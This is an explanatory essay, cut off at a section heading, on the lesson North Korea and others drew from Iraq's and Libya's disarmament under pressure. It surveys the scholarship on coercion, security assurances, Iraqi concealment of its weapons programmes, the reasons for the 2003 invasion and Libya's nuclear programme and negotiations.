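# Lessons states drew from Iraq and Libya about giving up weapons programmes under pressure

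## What the lesson claims

In January 2016, shortly after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, its state news agency KCNA published a commentary on why the country would keep its weapons. KCNA wrote that the governments of Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya "could not escape the fate of destruction" after losing the foundations of their nuclear development and "giving up nuclear programmes of their own accord". The commentary, as The Himalayan Times carried it, said both had made the mistake of yielding to pressure from a United States intent on regime change, meaning the removal of a government by a foreign power or with its decisive help.

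The disarmament lesson is the claim that a government which gives up its strategic weapons under pressure makes its own overthrow more likely. A strategic capability is a means of inflicting or preventing harm so great that it changes other states' basic policies. Nuclear weapons are a clear example. Chemical and biological weapons, which are also classed as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), are less certain to qualify, and it is an open question whether the most advanced AI could eventually do so.

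Four dates carry most of the story.

- 1991: A coalition led by the United States drives the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. In April the UN Security Council orders Iraq to eliminate its nuclear weapons programme, as Kerr recounts in *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* (2019). Iraq ends the programme that year. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraqi weapons after the later invasion, told the US Senate that inspectors had found no evidence of a restart, RFE/RL reported.
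- 2003: In March the United States leads an invasion of Iraq and removes Saddam. In December Libya, after months of talks with Britain and the United States, admits to a secret nuclear weapons programme and agrees to dismantle it.
- 2011: Civil war breaks out in Libya. NATO aircraft, American and British ones among them, help the rebels bring down Gaddafi, whom rebel fighters capture and kill.
- 2026: On 28 February the United States and Israel attack Iran, which has enriched uranium but no nuclear weapon, and kill its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In March the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un says that "the present situation clearly proves" his country right to have kept its arsenal, according to CNN's *Kim Jong Un uses Iran war to justify North Korea's decision*. Washington and Tehran sign a memorandum in June to end the war, and the ceasefire collapses on 8 July.

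KCNA's sentence combines two rather different histories. Gaddafi never had a bomb to give up, though in a popular version of the lesson, which appears in the BBC's *The Saddam factor in North Korea's nuclear strategy*, he gave it up and died for it, while Saddam fell because he had none. Libya had imported nuclear material, centrifuge components and weapon design information, Kerr writes, but could not yet produce a weapon. John Delury of Yonsei University told the BBC that North Korea saw Saddam's mistake as not possessing the weapons that others falsely accused him of having. The lesson therefore warns against trading a programme away, as Libya did, and against being unarmed while one's enemies believe otherwise, as Iraq was.

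### The argument in steps

People usually tell the lesson as a story. As an argument it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A state gave up a strategic capability because stronger states pressed it to.
2. Foreign powers later overthrew its government.
3. Had the state kept the capability, they would not have done so.
4. Nobody could hold the stronger states to the promises that went with disarmament.
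5. Therefore other governments that have such a capability, or are close to one, should keep it.

The lesson's premise is that a state gave something up, and the evidence for it is Iraq and Libya. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had done most of the work of destroying, removing or disabling Iraq's nuclear programme by the end of 1992. It acted under Security Council orders issued after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Libya handed over its equipment through negotiation. Iran fits the premise least well because it never built a weapon and, in 2015, accepted limits on its nuclear activities without ending them.

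An invasion overthrew Iraq's government, and a rebellion with foreign air support overthrew Libya's. The invasion came about twelve years after Iraq was ordered to disarm, and Gaddafi fell about eight years after Libya's bargain. Iran again differs, because the attackers killed its leader but the government stayed in place.

The claim that keeping a weapons capability would have prevented a government's overthrow is counterfactual, so it cannot be settled from archives. It matters most for Libya in 2011, where the answer depends on what Gaddafi's engineers could have built after 2003 and whether that would have kept the rebels' foreign backers out. The comparison is with North Korea, which kept its weapons and has not been invaded since.

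The evidence of broken promises comes again from Libya, and from two countries that KCNA left out. Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in the 1990s and received assurances, and Russia later invaded. Iran signed the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, and the United States withdrew from it in 2018. Iraq is a less clear case, because its elite complained that sanctions relief had never really been on offer. They concluded during the 1990s that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions, according to the political scientist Reid Pauly in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion.

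These cases alone don't support advice to every other state. The advice also assumes that other states resemble Iraq and Libya. South Africa, which had dismantled its finished weapons by September 1991, is one case for comparison. Kerr also lists South Korea and Taiwan, which abandoned the pursuit of nuclear weapons in response to American pressure. The advice further assumes that keeping a capability is safer than surrendering it, though keeping it may bring sanctions or an attack. Iran's experience is directly relevant to that assumption.

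### Threats, promises and attacks

Coercion is the use of threats to make another state do something, here to give up a weapons programme. For a threat to work, the target has to believe that it will be punished if it refuses and that it will not be punished if it complies. Pauly cites the fool in *King Lear*, who is whipped whether he tells the truth, lies or keeps quiet, and therefore says what he likes.

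States are surprisingly bad at coercing others with threats. American threats have worked 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how researchers count. Pauly counts at least twenty-one occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to uphold the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. He explains the difficulty partly by what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder for the target to believe it will be spared if it complies.

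A security assurance is a promise by one state not to attack or punish another, or to help it if someone else attacks. It often has no binding legal force, unlike a defence treaty such as NATO's. News reports often call such promises guarantees, as DW did in March 2026 when it reported that Kim had again refused to trade disarmament for them. In the disarmament lesson, a survival guarantee is a capability that leaders believe will by itself keep foreign powers from removing them. Someone who accepts the lesson trusts such a capability but not a security assurance.

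Unlike coercion, which leaves the target a choice, a preventive attack uses force to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. (A preemptive attack, strictly speaking, is a strike on an enemy who seems about to strike first, but politicians and journalists often use the two terms interchangeably.) Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. In *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, Park and Kidron (2026) argue that Israel's willingness to use force and accept the consequences stopped those three programmes, and that South Korea's refusal to take the same risk allowed North Korea's to succeed.

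In June 1994 Washington had a plan to strike the North Korean nuclear complex at Yongbyon. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, summoned the American ambassador to plead against it and told President Clinton that a war would kill countless people and wreck the economy. In his memoir he took credit for having the strike called off. Fourteen years later, he privately told an American diplomat that he regretted it.

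### Arsenals, programmes and threshold states

The danger of a preventive attack to the attacker depends on how advanced the target's weapons programme is. North Korea already has usable weapons. Croucher (2026), in *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea’s Little Rocket Man*, cites an estimate by SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, of around 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more. Park and Kidron call a strike on that arsenal hardly thinkable, because it would almost certainly bring a nuclear reply. South Africa had a much smaller arsenal of several devices. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

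An unfinished nuclear programme is one that has not yet produced a usable weapon. Iraq before 1991 and Libya before 2003 both had one. Pauly describes Iraq as having come close to being able to build a bomb, while Libya still lacked the means to make one. The phrase "gave up its weapons" can therefore mislead, because it fits South Africa, which gave up bombs, but not Libya, which gave up nuclear material, equipment and documents.

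A threshold state could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not done so. This label is harder to apply than the other two because it depends on an estimate of time, and sometimes on a guess about intentions. Iran is the standard example. It holds uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which needs comparatively little further work to reach the roughly 90 per cent usual in weapons. The war did not remove this material. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA noted regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels near Isfahan where Iran probably stores the uranium, and asked for access as soon as possible. Iran had suspended inspections of its bombed nuclear sites after the fighting of June 2025. Outsiders, at least, therefore cannot be certain how near Iran now is to a weapon.

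### Whose survival is at stake

According to the lesson, keeping weapons ensures survival, but a state can survive when its government and ruler do not. Delury told the BBC that North Korea expects its nuclear programme to protect the country's sovereignty, the Communist regime's control and Kim Jong Un's own rule. Iraq and Libya still exist as states, but the governments that Saddam and Gaddafi ran do not. A citizen might reasonably see the fall of a government as different from the conquest of a country, though the difference may hardly matter to the ruler.

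A ruler's personal safety matters in a dictatorship. Kim Jong Un's father, Kim Jong Il, disappeared from public view for 44 days during the 2003 war in Iraq, and observers at the time thought he feared being killed by a cruise missile.

Iran in 2026 shows the difference between removing a leader and removing a government more clearly than any earlier case. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, notes that the United States struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, with unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. The attackers killed many senior figures, but the structure of government survived, and Khamenei's son Mojtaba took his place. Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu, the American and Israeli leaders, had both indicated at the outset that regime change was the goal. Since regime change means removing a government, the war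 so far counts only as an attempt at it.

### Three questions

Much of the disagreement about Iraq and Libya comes from failing to separate what happened, what leaders concluded from it, and whether that conclusion follows. These questions require different kinds of evidence.

The evidence for what happened in Iraq and Libya comes from inspection reports, Security Council resolutions and the memories of participants. The record is fuller for Iraq, because American forces shipped Iraqi documents and recordings out of the country after the invasion, and historians can now follow Saddam's meetings with his advisers. Pauly writes that nobody knows what became of Libya's official archives after the civil war, so the account relies on British and American officials who took part in the 2003 deal.

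It is harder to establish what leaders concluded, because they can use the same words to express a belief or to justify a policy. Political scientists speak of learning when a leader's beliefs change through experience or through watching events elsewhere, but leaders can cite history without any such change. Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, lists five leaders who invoked the "lessons of Munich", from Harry Truman over Korea to George Bush in the Persian Gulf War, and asks whether such lessons influence decisions. Lebow and Zhang (2024), in *History, Learning, and International Relations*, think they often do, by helping to determine what counts as a threat and how to respond. KCNA's commentary could record a conclusion that North Korea's leaders drew from Iraq and Libya. It could also be a respectable justification for a policy they had already chosen, or a way to demand more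 in a future negotiation.

Outsiders also draw inferences about the lesson. A CNN headline was about Kim's use of the Iran war, but the article noted that his March 2026 speech did not mention Iran by name. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, told DW that the lesson of the attack on Iran for North Korea is that nuclear deterrence works. His reading of Pyongyang is probably a good one, but it is a different sort of evidence from a record of what Kim said to his generals.

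The lesson is sound if its premises are true and support the advice, regardless of whether the leader citing it is sincere. Kim could be sincere about Libya but wrong about what keeping the weapons programme would have done for Gaddafi, or he could cite Libya only for effect and still be right.

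## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: a state that had disarmed and was not believed

When the Gulf War ended in early 1991, Iraq was much closer to a nuclear weapon than foreign intelligence services had realised. It also had thousands of chemical weapons and a smaller, cruder stock of biological ones. That April, Security Council Resolution 687 ordered Iraq to give up all of these, along with every missile that could fly further than 150 kilometres. UNSCOM, a new UN inspection body, was to check the chemical, biological and missile work, and the IAEA was to check the nuclear work.

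The comprehensive sanctions that the Council had imposed in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, gave it a strong means of pressure. Before the war, Iraq had imported 70 per cent of its food, medicine and farm chemicals, according to Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*. Resolution 687 allowed the Council to lift the sanctions once Iraq had disarmed but did not require it to, and the United States had a veto.

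### Secret destruction in 1991

Saddam at first wanted to continue his weapons programmes. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, recalled an order to resume work straight after the ceasefire. The threat of renewed war soon persuaded Saddam to give up the weapons, but he remained secretive about them. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the weapons programmes, asked the senior scientists how to answer the UN. They advised a full confession, because the inspectors could go anywhere and nobody could hide programmes with thousands of employees. Kamil instead decided to declare only what outsiders already knew.

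The plan failed within weeks. In *Cheaters Dilemma*, a lecture at Oxford, Braut-Hegghammer (2023) describes how inspectors under David Kay photographed a convoy of 85 trucks carrying away equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, flew to Baghdad and offered the Iraqis a way out by suggesting that they might have misread the resolution. They told him they had no nuclear weapons programme, but admitted to having one a few days later.

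Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons that the inspectors did not know about. Saddam's government had just been caught hiding one programme, and it chose to destroy these weapons secretly rather than hand them over. In the summer of 1991 it burned some, blew up others and poured chemicals into the ground. It also got rid of much of the paperwork. Several Iraqi officials later explained independently that they had feared an attack if they admitted to more weapons. Saddam seems to have considered the matter closed. On a tape from August 1991, he tells his advisers that he has given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return.

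To verify that a state has destroyed its weapons, inspectors need to know how many it made and how many it destroyed. Iraq had made both numbers very hard to establish. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country for weapons, tried to account for Iraq's biological munitions. Iraq had declared 157 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads. *Regime Strategic Intent*, which sets out the group's findings, concludes that Iraq had destroyed all the warheads and at least 132 of the bombs. Even with American forces occupying the country and Saddam's ministers in custody, the group could not account for as many as 25 bombs, and it was not sure that the declared figure of 157 was right.

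The claim that Iraq disarmed in 1991 is accurate for its nuclear programme and, as far as anyone can tell, its stocks of finished weapons, but less so for its biological programme. Iraq greatly expanded Al Hakam, its main biological plant, between 1992 and 1994, and the Iraq Survey Group judged that, until the economy reached its low point in late 1995, Iraq intended to preserve the capability. The UN had the plant destroyed in 1996. So the inspectors who suspected during the first four years that Iraq was holding something back were correct.

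### The cheater's dilemma

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) explains why Iraq kept acting as though it had something to hide. It argues that Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal when both new revelations and continued denial made the lifting of sanctions unlikely.

Iraq's denials left gaps in its accounts, and the Security Council would not lift sanctions until they were filled. But admissions also hurt Iraq, because each new fact proved an earlier declaration false, reopened files that inspectors had nearly closed, and strengthened the case of governments that distrusted it. Some of the secrets were also crimes, including the testing of biological agents on political prisoners, and senior officials talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials.

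The dilemma was clearest in the spring of 1995, when UNSCOM presented hard evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to confess. He argued that Iraq had admitted to everything else, so it might as well admit to this and have the sanctions lifted. Kamil replied that a confession would mean permanent sanctions. Iraq had concealed the biological weapons inside its chemical declarations, so admitting to them would lead inspectors to re-examine its accounts of every programme. As a compromise, the government told the inspectors in July that it had produced biological agents in bulk but had never put them into weapons, which hardly anyone could believe.

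Braut-Hegghammer also argues that even when Saddam and his ministers decided to cooperate, they had trouble getting subordinates to obey. Ministers spent hours assuring their own staff that the order to help the inspectors was genuine. Some officials hid valuable papers, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens, either hoping to sell them or waiting for the government to fall. The Iraq Survey Group found two cases in which enrichment scientists had kept documents and equipment, apparently on their own initiative, because they expected the work to start again. Saddam's senior officials did not always believe him when he said the weapons were gone.

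Braut-Hegghammer bases this account on the captured Iraqi records, the private archives of Iraqi scientists and officials who dealt with the inspectors, and papers from their UN counterparts. The private archives may be biased in their owners' favour, but the disobedience appears in internal correspondence not written for foreign readers, and it embarrassed the people who recorded it.

American analysts read the same conduct differently. In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was almost certainly hiding things to keep its options open rather than from fear of exposing its past. That judgement was sensible after the incident with the trucks, but nobody seriously revisited it, even though UN inspectors privately told Washington and London in 1992 that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that only bookkeeping remained.

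Pauly accepts most of this account but thinks it blames confusion in Baghdad too much. He argues that Iraq held back because it had good reason to think its enemies would punish it for whatever it disclosed, and they did nothing to change its mind. He also doubts an older explanation, that Saddam was bluffing to stay in power and wanted Iran, Israel and his own population to think he might still be armed. UN inspectors suggested a version of this as early as 1992. Pauly found no new evidence for it in the Iraqi records, which show officials worrying about what the inspectors would do to them.

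### August 1995

On 7 August 1995 Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan after quarrels within the ruling family, and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. He described biological warheads for Scud missiles and a crash effort, begun after the invasion of Kuwait, to build a nuclear bomb in six months. Iraqi officials did not know what he was saying. Within a week they had listed every programme he knew about and whether Iraq had declared it. They packed documents, microfiches, computer disks and some centrifuge parts into crates and drove them to a chicken farm that Kamil owned, which let them blame the whole concealment on him. On 18 August they hinted to the inspectors that they should look there.

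Iraq's staged handover of weapons documents at a chicken farm obscured a real change of policy. The regime ordered information to be released to the UN without restriction. A 2004 CIA review, quoted by Pauly, called the handover a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and found that major concealment had ended in 1995, the year of the handover.

The discovery that Iraq had lied only weeks earlier about having filled biological weapons set back its progress in the Security Council, where France and Russia wanted to ease sanctions. UNSCOM began investigating Iraq's methods of concealment. That led it to ask for access to Saddam's palaces and security services, which the Iraqis took as proof that the inspections were a cover for removing him.

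After 1995 the inspectors found little that was new. A former UNSCOM inspector wrote in Dawn before the invasion that this "really meant they were hiding things better". The suspicion was understandable after years of Iraqi lies, but by that reasoning no inspection could ever have cleared Iraq, because even finding nothing would count as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

### What Washington wanted

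Although the resolution linked sanctions to weapons, American policy increasingly linked them to Saddam. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said that the United States disagreed with countries that wanted sanctions lifted if Iraq met its WMD obligations, and she called for a change of government in Baghdad. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this was the final blow to Iraqi cooperation, and is surprised that it did not come sooner. The United States had domestic reasons for its position, as a State Department official of the time told Pauly that Congress would have been furious if the administration had loosened sanctions drastically.

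Iraq's leaders had concluded that sanctions would continue whether or not they admitted inspectors. In February 1998 Aziz signed an agreement with Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, in which Iraq promised full cooperation (Eisenstadt 1998, *Assessing the UN-Iraq Accord*). Iraq stopped cooperating on 5 August. In October Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made the removal of Saddam's government the declared policy of the United States, and President Clinton signed it. The law came after the breakdown and so did not cause it, although the CIA later found that it had deepened Iraqi suspicions. Iraq gave way in November under threat of attack, then changed course again. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. Shortly before, Saddam had assured his colleagues, who evidently had doubts, that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even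 one screw".

Iraq's defiance probably came from its ability to evade sanctions as well as from despair, since evasion gave it less reason to bargain for their removal. It had accepted the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let it sell oil to buy food and medicine, and had learned to skim money from it. The Iraq Survey Group estimated that Iraq raised about $11 billion outside the approved channels between the early 1990s and the invasion, and judged that by the end of 1999 the country was close to seeing sanctions end in practice.

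### The return of the inspectors, and the invasion

After the inspectors left, some Iraqi scientists proposed new weapons projects. Officials rejected the proposals because the work would break UN resolutions and invite punishment. But Iraq did build missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and it drew up plans for others with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometres.

In September 2002, with the United States threatening war, Saddam agreed to let inspectors back. In November the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in breach of its obligations and demanded a new and complete declaration. Iraq produced thousands of pages. To avoid giving anyone a pretext, its officials cut some previously declared historical material and ordered staff at the sites never to mention nerve gas. Both precautions made outsiders suspect that Iraq was cleaning up evidence.

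Access was otherwise much better than in the 1990s. *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (Butt, 2019) reports that the inspectors made more than 700 visits to more than 500 sites from November to March. They found no revived nuclear programme, but they did find missiles that exceeded the range limit, which Iraq began destroying in early March. Amir al-Saadi, Saddam's scientific adviser, suggested ways to settle the remaining questions about 1991, and Blix, who now led the inspectors, thought these could work within months. Yet when Blix and the IAEA's Mohamed ElBaradei used a dinner in Baghdad in February to urge more openness, an Iraqi official told them that war was coming whatever either side did.

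He was very likely right. In April 2002 President Bush said he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go. In the last days before the invasion, Bush publicly gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country, but Pauly reports that he said in private, "if Saddam Hussein leaves, we'll go in anyway".

The Iraq Survey Group found no stocks of WMD beyond a few old, abandoned chemical shells. Iraq's ability to restart a nuclear programme had decayed steadily since 1991. The group also judged that Saddam had wanted to rebuild once sanctions ended, starting with missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, mainly because of Iran. Duelfer, its head, called the disarmament "a tactical retreat", as quoted by the Acronym Institute. The evidence for this intention is thinner than the evidence about the weapons. There was no written plan or team of planners. The group relied on what Saddam's lieutenants said they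 understood him to want, and they were speaking as prisoners who expected to stand trial.

### When threats and promises moved Iraq

Many American officials took Iraq's defiance as a sign that the threats had been too weak. Pauly tests this by judging, period by period, how believable and severe Iraq's leaders found the threats, and how far they believed that compliance would spare them.

| Period | Threat believable | Threat severe | Assurance believable | Did Iraq concede? |
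| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1981 | High | Low | Low | No |
| 1991 | High | High | High | Yes |
| 1991–93 | High | High | Medium | Yes |
| 1994 | High | High | Low | No |
| 1995 | High | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| 1996–98 | High | Medium | Low | No |
| 2002 | Higher | High | Low | Yes |
| 2003 | Higher | Higher | Lower | No |

The first row refers to Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor, after which Saddam put more resources into the nuclear programme and moved it underground. In 1994 he massed troops near Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for an end to sanctions, but backed down without getting it. Threats were believable in every period, including those in which Iraq defied them, so their credibility cannot explain why Iraq complied in some periods and not in others. Whether Iraq believed the assurances fits that pattern much better.

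Pauly's theory does not fit 2002, when Iraq readmitted inspectors although it had little hope of being spared. Pauly acknowledges this, but notes that Iraq had no programme left to concede. The concession of 1995 is also a slightly odd case. Nobody had made Iraq a better promise that August, but Kamil had told the inspectors so much that Iraq had little to lose by confessing. The ratings are also Pauly's own, and someone less persuaded of the theory might put a "medium" where he puts a "low". Still, the tapes do support his ratings. Saddam and his advisers repeatedly complain that nothing they hand over brings relief, and they rarely doubt that the Americans will hurt them.

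### Why the United States invaded

What the disarmament lesson can take from Iraq depends on why the war happened, and scholars still disagree about that.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) explains the 2003 Iraq war as a preventive war that a rational government could start by mistake. In its model, a weaker state may invest in a nuclear weapon, which brings a benefit only later, and a stronger state may attack before the weapon is ready. If the stronger state can see everything the weaker one does, and the weapon would harm it more than a war would, it can credibly threaten to attack as soon as work begins. The weaker state knows this and does not invest, so there is neither a weapon nor a war.

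Now suppose the stronger state can't be sure whether the weaker one is building a bomb. If it attacked only on firm proof, the weaker state would be tempted to build one in secret and reveal it once it was finished. The stronger state may therefore attack without proof, and sometimes it will attack a country that wasn't building a bomb. War becomes more likely as the stronger state's information gets worse, and as the expected shift in power grows relative to the expected losses from fighting.

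The model explains a good deal about Iraq. The attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed the administration's trust that its intelligence agencies would spot a danger in time, and made even a small chance of an Iraqi bomb seem intolerable. The easy victory of 1991 made another war look easy. The model also offers an explanation of why Washington did not attack North Korea, whose nuclear programme was real. Debs and Monteiro point out that North Korea could inflict terrible damage with conventional weapons alone. The United States also had so few options against North Korea already that a North Korean bomb would hardly reduce them.

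Ahsan Butt, a political scientist at George Mason University, objects that uncertainty about Iraq was falling when the war began. Four months of inspections had found no nuclear programme, which should have made a government that feared one less eager to fight. Butt adds that American intelligence agencies did not rank Iraq among their five most pressing concerns in early 2002, and that Congress, not the administration, asked them for a formal estimate of Iraq's weapons. He also complains that the evidence for the preventive account is largely speeches and memoirs by people who were promoting or defending the war.

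Butt argues that the United States fought a "performative war". In his view, the September 11 attacks had damaged its standing as a power that nobody dared to challenge. Afghanistan was too weak an opponent to restore that standing, but crushing a well-known and defiant enemy would impress everyone watching. He compares this to 1878, when Sir Henry Bartle Frere, the British high commissioner in southern Africa, wanted a war with the Zulus because he thought no treaty, however favourable, would teach the region the same respect. If this is right, no concession by Saddam could have prevented the war. Between December 2002 and March 2003 the Bush administration turned away several Iraqi approaches made through intermediaries, one of which would have let thousands of American troops or FBI agents search wherever they liked. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told a commander that the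 United States could not accept surrender under its strategy for Iraq.

The rejected offers are strong evidence that disarmament alone would not have satisfied Washington, but weaker evidence of what would have. An administration that wrongly but sincerely thought Saddam would always cheat might also have rejected them. Butt concedes that the preventive account is difficult to rule out.

*Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) sorts twenty years of this debate into two schools. The security school, led by the historian Melvyn Leffler, holds that frightened officials wanted to protect the country from a threat they believed in. The hegemony school, which includes Butt, holds that they wanted to preserve American dominance, or to spread democracy as a means to it, and used the weapons as a pretext. Stieb suggests that the hegemony school better explains why the target was Iraq,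 which had no part in the September 11 attacks, and that the security school better explains why the war came when it did. Few analysts on either side think the invasion would have happened without those attacks. Stieb adds from his own research that by the end of the 1990s politicians of both American parties already saw containment as a failing policy and Saddam's removal as the alternative.

### How well Iraq fits the lesson

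The governments that invaded Iraq in 2003 said it had weapons of mass destruction, and Braut-Hegghammer notes that countries across Europe and the Middle East thought it might. The bluntest version of the lesson, that Iraq was attacked because it had no such weapons, therefore cannot be quite right. The lesson is also hard to extend to chemical and biological weapons. Saddam believed that his had stopped the coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991, but the United States invaded in 2003 while publicly describing Iraq as armed with both.

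Nobody thought that Iraq had a nuclear weapon yet, and both schools give reasons why this made it a more attractive target. For Debs and Monteiro, it limited the harm Iraq could do in a war. Butt lists the lack of finished weapons among the things that made Iraq a convenient enemy. An Iraq with a working bomb in 2003 would probably have been safe from invasion. But Saddam had only an unfinished programme to give up. American bombing had wrecked much of it, and refusing to surrender the rest would have voided the ceasefire. Braut-Hegghammer and another historian of the programme, Gudrun Harrer, both think that Iraq would likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the 1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. On that view, Saddam lost his chance at a nuclear deterrent by invading in August 1990, before a bomb was ready.

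If Iraq was instead attacked because Washington suspected it of seeking weapons, the case supports nearly the opposite of the lesson states drew. On this reading, the danger lay in appearing to have a secret programme, and Saddam's worst mistake was destroying his weapons without inspectors present. South Africa also dismantled its arsenal in secret, but it could later show the IAEA records of where the nuclear material had gone.

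The remaining possibility is that the United States would have attacked regardless of what Iraq had or did. The evidence for this is strong for 2002 and 2003, and Pauly thinks that by then Saddam could not have prevented the invasion. The evidence is much weaker for the years before September 2001, when American policy was to contain him and wait for someone else to overthrow him. On this reading, North Korea's government was wrong to claim in April 2003 that disarmament had brought on the war, but disarmament did not protect Iraq either. It did not even bring an end to sanctions, the only reward that Resolution 687 had offered.

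## Libya, 2003 and 2004: what was given up and what was promised

Libya had a nuclear weapons programme in March 2003, when American troops entered Iraq in search of one that had ended twelve years earlier. Gaddafi had wanted a bomb almost since he took power in 1969. He tried to buy one from China, then Pakistan, then India, and all three refused, as Pauly recounts in *They Will Laugh at Us*, his chapter on Libya. At first he wanted it for prestige and because of Libya's rivalry with Israel. His motives changed in April 1986, when American aircraft struck Libya and hit one of his homes, after terrorists backed by Libya had bombed a Berlin nightclub. By 1990 he was saying that if Libya had missiles able to reach New York, nobody would think of attacking it. Although he had come to see the bomb as a guarantee of survival, he later gave up trying to build one.

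### What Libya had

Most of the nuclear equipment came from A. Q. Khan, who had run Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory and sold its technology on the black market. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to concentrate the isotope a bomb needs. In 1997 Libya acquired 20 complete centrifuges of an old type and parts for another 200. It planned to link them into three chains of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but by 2002 only the chain of nine was complete, and Libya had tested it without uranium. In 2000 Khan delivered two centrifuges of a better type, and Libya ordered 10,000 more. It paid him between $100 million and $200 million for a finished plant, due by June 2003.

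Khan also supplied drawings of a nuclear warhead, apparently a Chinese design from the 1960s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* (2006), Libyan officials told the IAEA that they had not checked whether the design was credible, because nobody in the country was competent to judge it. Journalists reported at the time that key parts of the design were missing and that the warhead would not have fitted on Libya's best missiles.

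Estimates of how far Libya was from a bomb varied widely. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said the programme was in its "very initial stages". American intelligence had thought Libya might build a warhead by 2007, but later decided that it had overestimated Libya's abilities. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Matuq Matuq, the programme's last director, both said Libya had been five years away. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, calls that figure clearly unrealistic in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. In her account, the programme was a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another, mostly because the Libyan state was too weak to run them. In 1986, for example, a uranium conversion plant arrived from Japan without assembly instructions and stayed in storage until 1998.

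Pauly accepts that Libya might never have built a bomb, but disputes the view that Gaddafi knew he was trading away something worthless. Libya was still spending heavily in 2002, and its leaders thought they were only a few years from success. Gaddafi could therefore have given up very little while believing it was a great deal. This makes his decision harder to explain and Libya a weaker example of a state giving up a strategic capability.

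Libya did have chemical weapons, and its army had used some against Chad in the 1980s. Its first declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the treaty banning them, listed about 23 tons of mustard agent, later corrected to 24.7 tonnes. Libya also had more than 3,500 empty munitions to put the agent in. Most of its missiles were Soviet Scud-Bs, with a range of about 300 kilometres, but it also had five North Korean Scud-Cs that could fly twice as far. British and American experts found no sign of a biological weapons programme.

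### Offers before the invasion of Iraq

Libya had been trying to trade away its nuclear programme for years. In 1992 it attempted to offer the programme to the United States, but the timing was poor and it got a cool reception. Britain and the United States had just charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the December 1988 bombing of an American airliner over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, which killed 270 people. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992 to make Libya hand the agents over. American policy was to get rid of Gaddafi, and a Libyan insider later told Braut-Hegghammer that officials saw nothing to gain, and perhaps a lot to lose, from disarming for a government that wanted to overthrow theirs. Libya went back to Khan in 1995.

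In 1998, Britain and the United States separated the dispute over the Lockerbie suspects from the dispute over Libya's weapons. The Security Council would suspend UN sanctions if Libya surrendered the suspects for trial by a Scottish court in the Netherlands. The United States would keep its own sanctions until Libya dealt with its weapons. Gaddafi worried that a concession would lead to further demands and eventually to his removal. Kofi Annan had to assure him in writing that nobody would use the trial to "undermine the Libyan regime". The suspects arrived in the Netherlands in April 1999.

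Secret talks with British and American officials began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that Libya offered at the first round to end its weapons programmes. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?*, give two reasons why the Americans did not take up the offer: intelligence reports showed no urgent danger, and the families of the Lockerbie victims insisted on settling the bombing first. In 2000 the Americans broke off the talks because they feared a leak during the presidential election.

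The talks resumed in October 2001, a month after the attacks on New York and Washington. William Burns, the new American negotiator, told the Libyans that the United States had no interest in regime change. But Abdul Rahman Shalgham, the Libyan foreign minister, recalled that President Bush warned them through Algeria's president that he would destroy their weapons himself if they did not give them up. Gaddafi condemned the attacks and offered intelligence about terrorists, but he also paid Khan for the enrichment plant.

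### The secret talks of 2003

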